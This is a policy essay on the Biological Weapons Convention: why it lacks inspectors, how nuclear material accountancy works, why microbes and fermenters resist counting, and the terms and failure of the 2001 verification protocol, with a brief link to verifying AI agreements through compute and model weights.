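# The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban with no countable material, and what it implies for AI agreements

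## What the Convention bans and what a countable material does for a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing, making, stockpiling or keeping biological weapons. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons in war, so a state could still lawfully own them. The Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and eight states that are not parties, including Israel, Egypt and Syria.

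The Convention has no inspectorate, and no international body has a standing right to enter a laboratory and check that a party is complying. An agreement between governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would be similarly hard to check, since AI also has many lawful uses. Nuclear treaties are the usual model for checking compliance, but they rely on a material that inspectors can weigh, and the Convention never had one.

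### The ban and its general-purpose criterion

In Article I, the treaty's central provision, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain any microbe, other biological agent or toxin (a poison that living things make) whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

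Diplomats call the wording about justification the general-purpose criterion. Article I does not list forbidden germs or set limits in grams or litres. A laboratory may lawfully keep a pathogen to test a vaccine, but not to prepare a weapon. Quantity counts as evidence of purpose, so a party raises suspicion if it holds far more of an agent than its vaccine work could use. But how much is too much depends on the work.

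This vague criterion covers new agents as soon as biologists find or make them, whereas a list would have gone out of date. It also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and it still allows medical uses. But it makes compliance harder to check. Finding a dangerous microbe is not enough to establish a violation, because that depends on what the owner intends to do with it.

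The wording goes back to a British draft of 10 July 1969, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019). That draft referred to agents with "no independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes". The final text dropped "independent" and added "protective", which allows defensive work such as immunising soldiers. The British draft also prohibited research aimed at producing weapons. The final Article I bans development but does not mention research, which made it harder to distinguish a permitted study from a forbidden programme.

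Article II gave the parties nine months from entry into force to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. In January 1976 the heads of all U.S. federal departments and agencies certified to the President that their organisations had been in full compliance as of the deadline, 26 December 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. The treaty did not require an outsider to check these certifications.

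### Why the treaty has no inspectors

A party that suspects another of a violation has two routes under the Convention. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Article VI lets a party lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint must include "all possible evidence", so the accuser needs evidence before an investigation starts. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, the three governments with which other states deposited their ratifications, all held vetoes on the Council.

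Even this was weaker than the British had proposed. Under their 1969 draft, a state that believed itself under biological attack could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, and a companion resolution asked him to prepare so that he could investigate "without delay". Complaints about production would have gone to the Security Council. The final treaty kept only the procedure for complaining to the Council. Tucker writes in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* that the Convention lacks any formal measures to ensure that its members comply. The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange data every year, and an attempt to add a binding verification protocol failed in 2001.

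Historians and participants give three reasons for the omission, and the evidence for them is uneven.

British ministers doubted that inspection could work. In August 1968 Britain proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones, which diplomats had always treated together. Robinson (2008) wrote in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together* that the reasons for this proposal were "still not entirely clear", but extracts from the British working paper in CBW Events' *August 2018 selections* (2018) give part of the reasoning. The British delegation thought states would probably not give up making chemical weapons without "adequate verification procedures". For microbial weapons, which most people abhorred even more and whose use in war nobody had established, it saw a choice between writing new obligations and "doing nothing at all".

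The technical doubt was put most plainly a year later, on 21 July 1969, when a member of Parliament asked Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, whether his draft could allow action before a complaint and not only after one. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, Mulley replied that the nature of the weapons made it impossible to have an advance inspection that "would guarantee no possible illicit manufacture was taking place". He was surely right about that, but inspections that fall short of a guarantee may still catch some cheats and worry others. Someone had already made this point to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in a letter from the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968) in Stockholm, writing that "safeguards which are a lot less than perfect may nevertheless be adequate". The letter also mentions a Swedish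 suggestion of "verification by challenge", under which a state that came under suspicion would have to answer it. Mulley's reply did not address partial verification of this kind.

American policy changed during the talks. According to the same letter, the American delegation in Geneva had wanted the drafting to wait until a working group had reported on the possibilities of verification, and the letter writer wondered whether this was procrastination. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare without waiting for a treaty, and in February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins. Canada, Sweden and Britain then stated that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) treats the fact that a major possessor disarmed before the treaty as one of the features that set the Convention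 apart.

Signing required Washington to give up nothing it had not already given up, but that alone does not show that it had less reason to hold out for inspectors. A state that has disarmed alone might want inspectors more than ever, to be sure that its rivals were disarming too. It has less reason to insist on them only if it thinks that a rival's weapons would make little difference, and Nixon's administration did regard biological weapons as militarily almost useless. The U.S. Department of State records a related argument from the negotiations, that many states kept chemical weapons to deter an attack in kind and would want "reliable assurance" before giving them up, while biological weapons presented "less intractable problems".

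Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm Conference of 1986 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles of December 1987. His remark concerns Soviet arms control policy in general, not a particular dispute over biological weapons, and the British draft contained no standing inspectorate. The Soviet government did oppose a separate biological treaty until 30 March 1971, when it reversed itself and tabled a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The Americans and the Soviets submitted identical texts that August.

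Of the three reasons, the Soviet one seems sufficient on its own. Even if the British had believed in inspection and the Americans had insisted on it, the Soviet Union would not have joined a treaty with routine inspectors in 1972. The missing inspectorate is therefore hard to read as proof that biology cannot be inspected, because nobody had to settle that question to end up with a treaty without inspectors. Some governments saw the gap at the time. When the UN General Assembly commended the Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty.

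### How nuclear safeguards use a countable material

Nuclear weapons pose the same problem of purpose, since the reactors and fuel plants that serve a power station can also serve a bomb programme. They are easier to police because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. A stock of plutonium does not grow on its own, and the common isotope takes about 24,000 years to lose half of its atoms. Its radiation also lets instruments identify and measure it. Plutonium is the standard example of a countable material, meaning a physical substance or object that a forbidden activity needs, that stays what it is, and whose amount people can measure and track.

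The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear plants, builds its checks on this. The operator of a plant keeps books on everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator measures all the material on site and reports the result, and inspectors compare the report with the books and re-measure a part of the stock themselves. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved anything. The procedure is called material accountancy, and its arithmetic is that of any warehouse:

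opening stock + receipts − shipments − stock found = material unaccounted for

Suppose a store of plutonium opens the year with 500 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. According to its records, it should then hold 510 kg, but inspectors find 508 kg, so 2 kg are missing. To judge how serious that is, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the missing material is a quarter of a significant quantity.

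The gap may also be only measurement error. Suppose that each of the two stocktakings has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 kg, and ignore the smaller errors in receipts and shipments. The two errors combine as the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.4 kg. A store with nothing missing would then show a discrepancy of 2 kg or more, in either direction, about one time in six. So the inspectors have reason to measure again and ask questions, but not yet to make an accusation. A gap of 8 kg would be nearly six times the combined error, and chance could not plausibly explain it.

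A thief might take 2 kg a year for four years, keeping each loss within the measurement error. Inspectors can detect this by adding up the four annual balances. Each year's closing measurement is also the next year's opening measurement, so the errors in between cancel out, and the sum shows 8 kg missing with the same typical error of 1.4 kg. The method works less well at high volumes. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures its flow to within 0.1 per cent has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

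Inspectors can follow this procedure without determining the owner's intentions. A state makes a promise about purpose, but inspectors measure kilograms, using a method both sides can agree on in advance. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the equation would fail at its first term, the opening stock, because living agents reproduce and the starting amount doesn't predict what an inspector should find later.

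Accountancy covers only the material that a state has declared, and better scales cannot change that. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material. During that time Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium with undeclared equipment. This work did not appear in the accounts, and inspectors uncovered its scale only after the Gulf War.

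The IAEA afterwards sought wider powers, which states accept by joining the Additional Protocol. Its published conclusions still distinguish between whether declared material stayed in peaceful use and whether undeclared material exists. In one round of assessments during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities for 72 countries. For another 105, it reached this conclusion only about declared material, because 45 had no Additional Protocol in force and the agency was still evaluating whether the other 60 had anything undeclared. For the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's conclusion covers only material in selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

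Counting is still useful despite Iraq's case, because it makes a state increasingly likely to be caught if it takes plutonium or enriched uranium from its declared plants. To avoid that risk, the state has to build a second, secret supply, with its own equipment, staff and sources of uranium. That takes years and money, and it gives intelligence services and inspectors more to find.

The search for a countable material in AI starts with how developers make current AI systems, which is through a training run. This is a long computation in which specialised chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The final numbers from the training run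 are the model weights, which make up the trained system. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

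## Why germs and laboratory equipment gave inspectors nothing to count

Nuclear inspectors assume that the amount of plutonium in a store changes only when people add or remove some. They can't assume this about any stock of germs, and laboratory equipment is not much easier to count, because brewers and vaccine makers use it too.

### A stock that grows

A harmless laboratory bacterium in ideal conditions divides about every 30 minutes. Each division doubles the number of cells, and a day has room for 48 divisions, so one cell becomes

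2^48 ≈ 2.8 × 10^14 cells

in a day. A single cell weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, which puts the day's growth at something like 280 grams. No culture keeps this up for long. A second day at the same rate would produce about 80 billion tonnes, and the cells run out of food and space long before that. So the food and the container set the final amount, and the size of the starting stock hardly matters.

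Suppose a treaty allowed each laboratory a fixed quantity of some germ. A laboratory with a thousandth of that amount would be about ten doublings short of the limit, since 2^10 is 1,024. At one doubling every half hour, it would reach the limit in five hours. Starting with a millionth, it would need about 20 doublings, or ten hours. Many germs grow more slowly, and viruses multiply only inside living cells, so reaching the limit may take days or longer. Even so, a limit on stocks would not constrain a party that could exceed it between inspections.

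Theft is hard to detect for the same reason. Stealing 2 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a culture grows back after someone takes a sample, and copying a file of model weights leaves no gap. Toxins are a partial exception because they do not reproduce, though most come from living things that do.

### Russia's thresholds

States argued about quantities for years in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a verification protocol to the Convention from 1995 to 2001. Russia wanted the protocol to define the terms of Article I, and its papers on the subject include the two-page *Article 2, (Definitions) and criteria* (1999). According to Alan Zelicoff's *An Impractical Protocol*, Russia also proposed specific thresholds for the quantities of agent that a party could justify. Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, served on the American delegation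 until 1999.

The general-purpose criterion does not specify how much is too much, and a numerical limit would settle that. Some states told the Ad Hoc Group that verification required such definitions. Others replied that defining the terms of Article I would amend the Convention by the wrong procedure.

Zelicoff objected to the thresholds because organisms can reproduce without limit, and he writes that their capacity to do so "makes a mockery of arbitrary thresholds". He also thought that Russia wanted to narrow the ban to undo its past violations and perhaps hide continuing work. He was an opposing delegate, and the proposal alone cannot confirm his reading. But a threshold would open a loophole whatever the motive. Article I forbids even a gram that has no peaceful justification, whereas under a threshold a party could keep the permitted quantity for any purpose and claim to be within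 the rules. Tucker, in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, likewise called absolute ceilings "not technically feasible" and warned against anything that would qualify Article I.

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had rejected limits on quantity some years earlier, for different reasons. In *Scientific Aspects of Control of Biological Weapons* (1994), a small group of its fellows, most of them experts in microbiology, genetics and related fields, reasoned that a limit would have to be a number of lethal doses, different for every agent. Such doses are hard to determine for live agents, and results from animals may not hold for people. Countries also differ in how much they legitimately need. Zelicoff attributes the objection that germs multiply to "all technical experts", but the Royal Society's reasons would hold even if germs did not multiply, and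 the one about national needs also applies to toxins.

The Royal Society proposed instead that each party declare every year which agents and toxins it had produced, how much of each, and why. Like Article I, this proposal treats quantity as evidence of purpose. A large unexplained amount is grounds for suspicion, but a small amount offers little reassurance because the party could produce more later.

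One version of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* put the heading "Thresholds" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that has not been agreed. In 2000, the Arms Control Association still listed the role of threshold quantities among the open disputes. Part of the Russian idea survived in the composite text, the compromise draft that the group's chairman issued on 30 March 2001. According to Zelicoff, the draft required states to declare listed agents that they held above certain amounts. A threshold for declarations is much less dangerous than one for legality, because a state that stays below it gains no permission to do anything.

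### Germs in the wild and empty stores

Undeclared plutonium is a serious finding because almost none occurs in nature. A germ, however, may come from the local soil. Tucker gives the example of anthrax, which can be present naturally at low concentrations, so inspectors may need control samples from elsewhere to interpret a positive test. Even then, he argues, they should check the result against interviews, production records and what they see on site.

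A violator can also attribute an outbreak caused by its weapons work to natural disease. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a Soviet biological facility in Sverdlovsk. The United States blamed a release of spores from the facility, and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Livestock do catch anthrax, so outsiders could not simply dismiss the Soviet account, and in 1994 the Royal Society still described the American allegation as neither proved nor disproved. Evidence that has emerged since then supports the American account.

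A state can also obtain many agents from nature, so there is no mine, reactor or enrichment plant through which the whole supply has to pass.

An empty store also proves little. Even if inspectors had watched every party destroy its stocks under Article II, they would not have learned whether any party had weapons a year later. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of agent, made in advance. A militarily significant quantity of a biological agent can be measured in kilograms, as Tucker explains, and a state can produce it when needed without keeping a long-term stockpile. A cheating state needs to keep only the ability to make the agent, and a country with a vaccine industry already has much of that ability.

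### Equipment for vaccines, beer and weapons

Inspectors could count fermenters more easily than organisms, but the count would mostly reflect the size of a country's food and drug industries. A fermenter is a large, easily recognized metal vessel in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. It is dual-use, meaning usable for both permitted and forbidden purposes. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. According to Zelicoff, legitimate work in a vaccine or pharmaceutical plant has every hallmark of weapons production except the last step, when workers would load the material into delivery vehicles.

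Inspectors would also have many sites to cover. When the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, its negotiator, Donald Mahley, estimated that thousands, if not tens of thousands, of American facilities might be relevant to the Convention, and said that their number and locations kept changing (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). At 100 visits a year, inspectors would need a century to see 10,000 sites once.

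Mahley was arguing against the protocol, and his figure is the largest possible because he counted everything "potentially relevant". Nobody would have had to inspect it all. Tucker wanted governments to combine several criteria to pick out a smaller set of high-risk facilities. But any such selection leaves out other capable plants, and an inspector cannot tell from the equipment alone whether those are innocent.

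Controlling equipment sales runs into the same difficulty. The Royal Society estimated that restrictions on seed cultures, large-scale production equipment and containment facilities could delay a weapons programme by one to two years at most, and would risk harming peaceful work in developing countries.

### What other treaties could count

Zelicoff describes how the American delegation compared biology with the subjects of earlier treaties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces limited missiles, which are countable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which are visible. Another treaty capped the yield of underground nuclear tests, and yield is measurable. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals that, he says, do not occur in nature. In Zelicoff's view, biological weapons control can rely on none of these properties.

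Saying that inspectors had nothing to count is a slight oversimplification. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lists two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin. The Biological Weapons Convention bans not only germs but also munitions, which inspectors can count. Munitions, spraying equipment and facilities for large aerosol experiments have far fewer innocent explanations than a culture in a freezer, which is roughly why the Royal Society urged inspectors to pay special attention to them.

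Munitions are a poor thing to count because they come last. A state can put off filling them until it has decided to use them, and Tucker doubted that a programme even needs highly specialised delivery systems. So Zelicoff's four properties matter less than a condition he leaves unstated. The violator must be unable to do without the countable item, and the item must appear early enough for others to react. Missiles and plutonium meet that condition. In biology, the indispensable items are the organism, the food it grows on and the vessel it grows in, all of which have innocent uses.

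### Chemistry as the middle case

Dual-use industries can still be inspected. The chemical industry makes pesticides, plastics and medicines, and some of its plants could also make nerve agents, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate. Its inspectors had already carried out more than 100 inspections when Tucker wrote, not long after the treaty entered into force in April 1997.

Chemical weapons inspectors' main advantage is that chemicals don't multiply. Manufacturers make chemical weapons from precursors, the ingredients that react to form the final agent, and the amount of agent they can make is proportional to the amount of precursor they use. If a tonne of some precursor makes at most a tonne of agent (the true ratio varies with the chemical) and a plant cannot account for ten tonnes of it, inspectors know that the missing precursor can make at most ten tonnes of agent.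 They can't set such a limit for a missing vial of bacteria, because the bacteria can be grown into more.

Fewer sites are relevant to chemical weapons than to biological ones. Mahley explained that the key chemical precursors have lawful uses, but that for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants. Because the substances are toxic and corrosive, those plants need infrastructure that an outsider can recognise. Governments could therefore require every such plant to be declared and regularly inspected. Finding an undeclared plant would then be reason enough to ask what it was for. Nobody expects a complete list of biology laboratories, so finding an undeclared one would not raise the same question.

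Chemicals are still much harder for inspectors to track than plutonium. Factories all over the world could make forbidden agents, and armies in the First World War used ordinary industrial chemicals such as chlorine as weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention monitor the main ways of making chemical weapons and accept some risk on the others.

Tucker and Mahley agreed on most of these technical differences but drew opposite conclusions. Mahley held that no modification could make the chemical model work for biology. Tucker thought it wrong to copy the chemical rules wholesale, but he thought several could be adapted, and he expected a mix of short-notice visits and challenge inspections to deter some violators. They disagreed about how much an imperfect check is worth, which technical facts about germs and fermenters cannot settle.

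### Two ways of being dual-use

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain in general terms why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. They sort military technologies by two variables, which they call distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It can be assessed from four attributes: the physical properties of the technology, how far the military and civilian paths of development diverge, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian items into weapons. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. Military and civilian uses of biology are hard to tell apart on all four attributes, because the agents are microscopic, the equipment is shared, little deployment is visible, and conversion is quick. When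 distinguishability is low, the parties need closer monitoring to detect a violation.

Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines what else an inspector learns during a visit. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little beyond nuclear matters, because the technology is expensive and separate from other activities. Inspecting a biotechnology company may reveal trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Tucker observed that engineered microorganisms, new drugs and manufacturing steps are highly proprietary, whereas most chemical products are not.

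Low distinguishability makes the parties want more access, while high integration makes them less willing to grant it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place biotechnology in it from 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began. In their view, nuclear technology is just as hard to distinguish, but it is niche, so states could accept intrusive inspectors.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were on well-known open pads. American negotiators then stopped demanding inspections,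 and the two sides agreed on limits. Civilian and military biology have not separated in this way and, if anything, have grown closer.

Of the 24 technologies in the study, five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement the study finds there. The study counts the treaty as support for its theory because verification problems left the treaty flawed. That is somewhat generous, since the theory predicts that no agreements will appear in the dead zone, and this one did. The theory better explains why the treaty has no inspectors, although Soviet refusal would explain that too.

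The two variables also do not clearly distinguish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, from the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology as niche because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but they describe biological agents as equally confined to specialised units, and both civilian industries as integrated throughout the economy. More of the difference comes from the fact that chemical weapons require precursors in proportion to the amount of agent produced, and plants that inspectors can recognise. Daley, who applies the framework to the failed protocol, writes that disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls also contributed to its failure, and that the technology made those disputes harder to resolve.

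### Partial substitutes

Negotiators and their advisers looked for something else to measure. The Royal Society agreed with an earlier group of government experts that verification should combine several criteria rather than rely on any one.

If the container limits how much a culture can produce, a country's total fermenter capacity limits how much it can grow at one time. The composite text therefore required states to declare items such as 50-litre fermenters. But capacity doesn't show what a plant has actually made, and breweries also have plenty of it. The total also excludes vessels too small to require declaration and any that a state leaves off its form. Zelicoff thought an undeclared fermenter would go unnoticed among the thousands of laboratory buildings in Russia.

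Growth medium, the nutrient mixture that microbes feed on, comes closest to a precursor. The amount consumed puts some limit on the amount grown, and UN inspectors in Iraq used this effectively in the 1990s. Under the composite text, facilities that worked with listed agents had to describe their raw materials, including media. However, Tucker notes that no feedstock is used only for biological weapons and that media are widely available. Hospitals, for example, use them to diagnose infections. Records of media would therefore miss undeclared supplies, and even complete records would not identify what had been grown.

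High-containment laboratories have sealed rooms and filtered air to protect their staff and the public from dangerous germs. There are relatively few of them, and the parties' yearly data exchange covers them. Tucker wanted governments to declare and monitor all those that handle dangerous pathogens, especially those under military control. He also warned that containment is not a reliable sign of a weapons programme, because the American and British programmes of the 1950s and 1960s had only rudimentary containment. Inspectors who looked for it would find states that care about safety, not necessarily those with weapons programmes. Zelicoff asked whether any serious student of the subject believed that Iran, Syria, Libya or North Korea followed Western safety standards, or would declare such laboratories if they did.

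Making biological weapons also takes hands-on skill. Written instructions leave out much of what experienced laboratory workers know, and groups without that experience have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve agent in 1995, also worked on biological weapons but never managed to spread an agent on a large scale. The scarcity of this skill has probably prevented more attacks than inspectors have. It is much less useful for checking on a government, which can recruit from its own universities and vaccine institutes. An inspector can count microbiologists but can't see which of them have learned something they should not have. Skill, like germs, can be passed on without the giver losing it, so a register of known weapons scientists would miss their students. The Royal Society rejected restrictions on the transfer of know-how as "virtually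 impossible to accomplish", since medicine and agriculture depend on the same knowledge.

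## The verification protocol: its terms, its failure in 2001 and what followed

No single measurement could replace a count of germs, so the Convention's parties asked whether combining several imperfect checks would work better. In September 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX (for "verification experts"), to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group held four sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, who later also chaired the Ad Hoc Group.

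### The expert study of 1992 and 1993

VEREX had to look for measures that could determine whether a state was doing anything Article I forbids. The experts judged each measure by six criteria, including how much information it would provide, whether it could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would endanger commercial secrets.

Delegations suggested 21 verification measures. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) lists 12 that work from outside a facility. These include declarations, in which states list their relevant facilities and activities, as well as reading scientific publications, collecting export data and studying satellite pictures. Most of the other nine require entering the facility. Inspectors might interview staff, look around, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples, examine workers medically, or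 leave instruments or observers for continuous monitoring.

According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was making or keeping biological weapons. They considered some measures inherently unable to distinguish permitted from prohibited work unless combined with other measures.

The experts then examined five combinations of measures as examples. In one, inspectors would interview staff, look around, identify equipment, audit records and take samples, all on site. The experts assumed that the strengths and weaknesses of measures normally just add up, but they looked for cases where a combination did better than the sum and found some. Suppose a plant's records show that it bought enough growth medium for 10,000 litres of culture, while its manager says in an interview that it grew 4,000. Neither figure is suspicious by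 itself, but inspectors could ask about the difference.

Pearson, who had earlier headed Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, points to another idea in the experts' papers. Years of declarations and audits would show what normal microbiology looked like in a given country, and inspectors could then notice departures from it. This pattern would partly serve the purpose of an opening balance in nuclear accountancy. But the method depends on judgement, and a state that already had a weapons programme when the checks began could pass it off as normal.

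The experts concluded cautiously that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the Convention, and that some combinations could provide useful information. They did not claim that any combination would catch a violator. They also warned that combining measures could make some weaknesses worse, and that many measures would need an agreed list of agents, which was difficult to draw up. Since VEREX had to adopt its report by consensus, the wording went only as far as the most sceptical government would allow. The report is therefore weak evidence that verification would work, though it is fairly strong evidence that no government in 1993 was prepared to insist that verification was technically hopeless.

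### From the study to a draft treaty

A special conference of the parties considered the report in September 1994. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), a personal summary by the chairman of its main committee, records general support for a legally binding instrument. Many delegations hoped for a draft by 1996. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group and told it to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in such an instrument, a mandate that allowed a verification treaty but did not guarantee one.

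Governments' early positions look surprising beside their later ones. Pearson recounts that at the first VEREX session in 1992, India proposed letting inspectors visit any site, declared or undeclared, unannounced and as often as they chose. Iran suggested that the World Health Organization could monitor every declared biological facility each year. Brazil was more cautious. In 1994 it wanted routine inspections only at the most sensitive sites, because states would probably have to declare so many. Donald Mahley, who rejected the protocol for the United States in 2001, told the 1994 conference that a protocol should help by setting "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies or ambiguities".

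The US government supported a protocol in 1994 and opposed it in 2001, speaking through the same official both times. The properties that make germs uncountable cannot by themselves explain the reversal, because they had not changed. The biotechnology industry had grown, however, and a new administration had taken office, so the change of mind was not necessarily unreasonable.

From the summer of 1997 the Ad Hoc Group negotiated over the bracketed "rolling text", but by early 2001 the remaining disputes had stalled the talks. South Africa, the European Union and others asked Tóth for a complete text of his own, and he issued one on 30 March after months of private consultations. The 210-page composite text kept most of what delegations had already agreed and offered a compromise wherever they still disagreed.

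### What a state would have declared

The protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, in Geneva or The Hague. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the organization's three parts: a yearly conference of all members, an Executive Council of 51 elected states, and a Technical Secretariat, led by a director-general, that would send out the inspectors. The design followed the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2010, Mahley called that model an "albatross around the neck" of the negotiations (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

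The system began with declarations. Each state would have had 180 days after the protocol took effect for it to describe any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it became bound by the Convention, along with its defensive programmes of the previous ten years. After that, it would have had to declare current facilities and activities every year by 30 April.

Not every laboratory would have had to appear on the forms. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, a detailed and favourable evaluation of the draft, set out the conditions, which diplomats called triggers:

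- A state would declare every maximum-containment laboratory, the kind built for the most dangerous germs.
- It would declare a high-containment facility, one step down, only if its working area exceeded 100 square metres and it had made vaccines, carried out certain other production, or genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list.
- Facilities for containing plant diseases also counted only above a minimum working area of 100 square metres.
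- Work with a listed agent counted if it went together with production equipment of a specified kind, certain genetic engineering or certain work with aerosols.
- Makers of vaccines, microorganisms and biological pest-control agents had to declare their plants under specified circumstances.

States would also have summarised all their biodefence work, though the text limited how many defence facilities they had to describe and exempted the smaller ones.

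The negotiators did find some things to measure, such as floor area and fermenter volume. But these describe facilities, not weapon material, and a laboratory of 95 square metres is hardly safer than one of 105. The thresholds kept the number of forms manageable, and Pearson and colleagues welcomed them because they left out facilities "of very little relevance". That choice is reasonable for surveying a country's larger capabilities, but much less so for finding a small programme whose directors know the thresholds.

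A state that failed to declare would have faced increasing penalties. If its first declarations were a year late, or its annual ones six months late, it would have lost access to other states' declarations, and the Executive Council would have considered further measures. After two years, or one year for annual declarations, more penalties would have followed automatically. The penalties available included losing the right to sit on the Council and to vote in the conference.

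### One vaccine plant under the protocol

If a company made a livestock vaccine in a high-containment area of 150 square metres, its government would have had to declare the plant, because it produced vaccine and the area was over the limit. The Secretariat would have analysed the declaration and entered the plant in a random draw of declared facilities for transparency visits, which did not imply any suspicion. An antibiotics factory might have had to supply only general information. Factories that made microbial products for public sale would have stayed out of the draw at least until the protocol's first review conference.

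The organisation could make at most 120 visits a year. Between 60 and 90 would be transparency visits, and between six and 30 would be assistance visits, which a state could request for help with, for example, filling in its forms. Visits to clarify a doubtful declaration would also count towards the 120. States would be drawn at random for transparency visits, with each state's chance proportional to the number of facilities it had declared, but no state would receive more than seven in a year. Every state with declared facilities would receive at least two in five years, and no single facility would receive more than three in that time.

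How often would inspectors have come to the vaccine plant? Suppose that the parties together declared 1,000 facilities open to random visits and that the Secretariat made 75 such visits a year. The plant's chance in any one year would be 75/1,000, or 7.5 per cent. Its chance of at least one visit in five years would be

1 − (1 − 0.075)^5 ≈ 32 per cent.

If instead the plant stood in a country with 200 of the 1,000 facilities, the country's proportional share would be 15 visits a year, which the limit would cut to seven. The plant's chance of a visit would fall to 7/200, or 3.5 per cent, in any year and about 16 per cent over five years. A country whose only declared facility was this plant would be sure of at least two visits over those five years. The limits were meant to spread visits fairly among governments, and they did, but they also made visits least likely for plants in the countries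 with the largest industries.

If the draw selects the plant, the government is told 14 days in advance which facility the visitors want to see and when they expect to arrive. The team has at most four people. They may normally bring instant cameras, voice recorders, protective equipment and personal computers, but only the hosts may operate the cameras, and the hosts decide whether the visitors may use the rest. The list does not include sampling equipment. The government must give the visitors enough access to do their job, but it decides how far that access goes, and it receives copies of everything they collect. If the plant wants advice, for instance on a matter covered by the protocol's cooperation programmes, the team can stay up to two days longer.

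The visits were meant to check whether declarations matched what went on at the plant, to encourage complete declarations and to keep the Secretariat familiar with the industry. A government filling in a declaration would know that visitors might later compare it with the plant. The visits were not meant to expose a hidden weapons programme, and on these terms they could hardly have done so.

Suppose a neighbouring state notices that the company's sales brochure advertises twice the fermenter capacity that the government declared. The neighbour may ask for an explanation, or the director-general may raise the discrepancy. The government must reply within 20 days, and a meeting can follow. If that doesn't settle the matter, the director-general can suggest that the government offer a clarification visit. If the government makes no offer within 21 days, the Executive Council can vote to impose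 a visit, with seven days' notice and the same protections for the host as in a transparency visit. These periods add up to 48 days, not counting the meeting and the vote.

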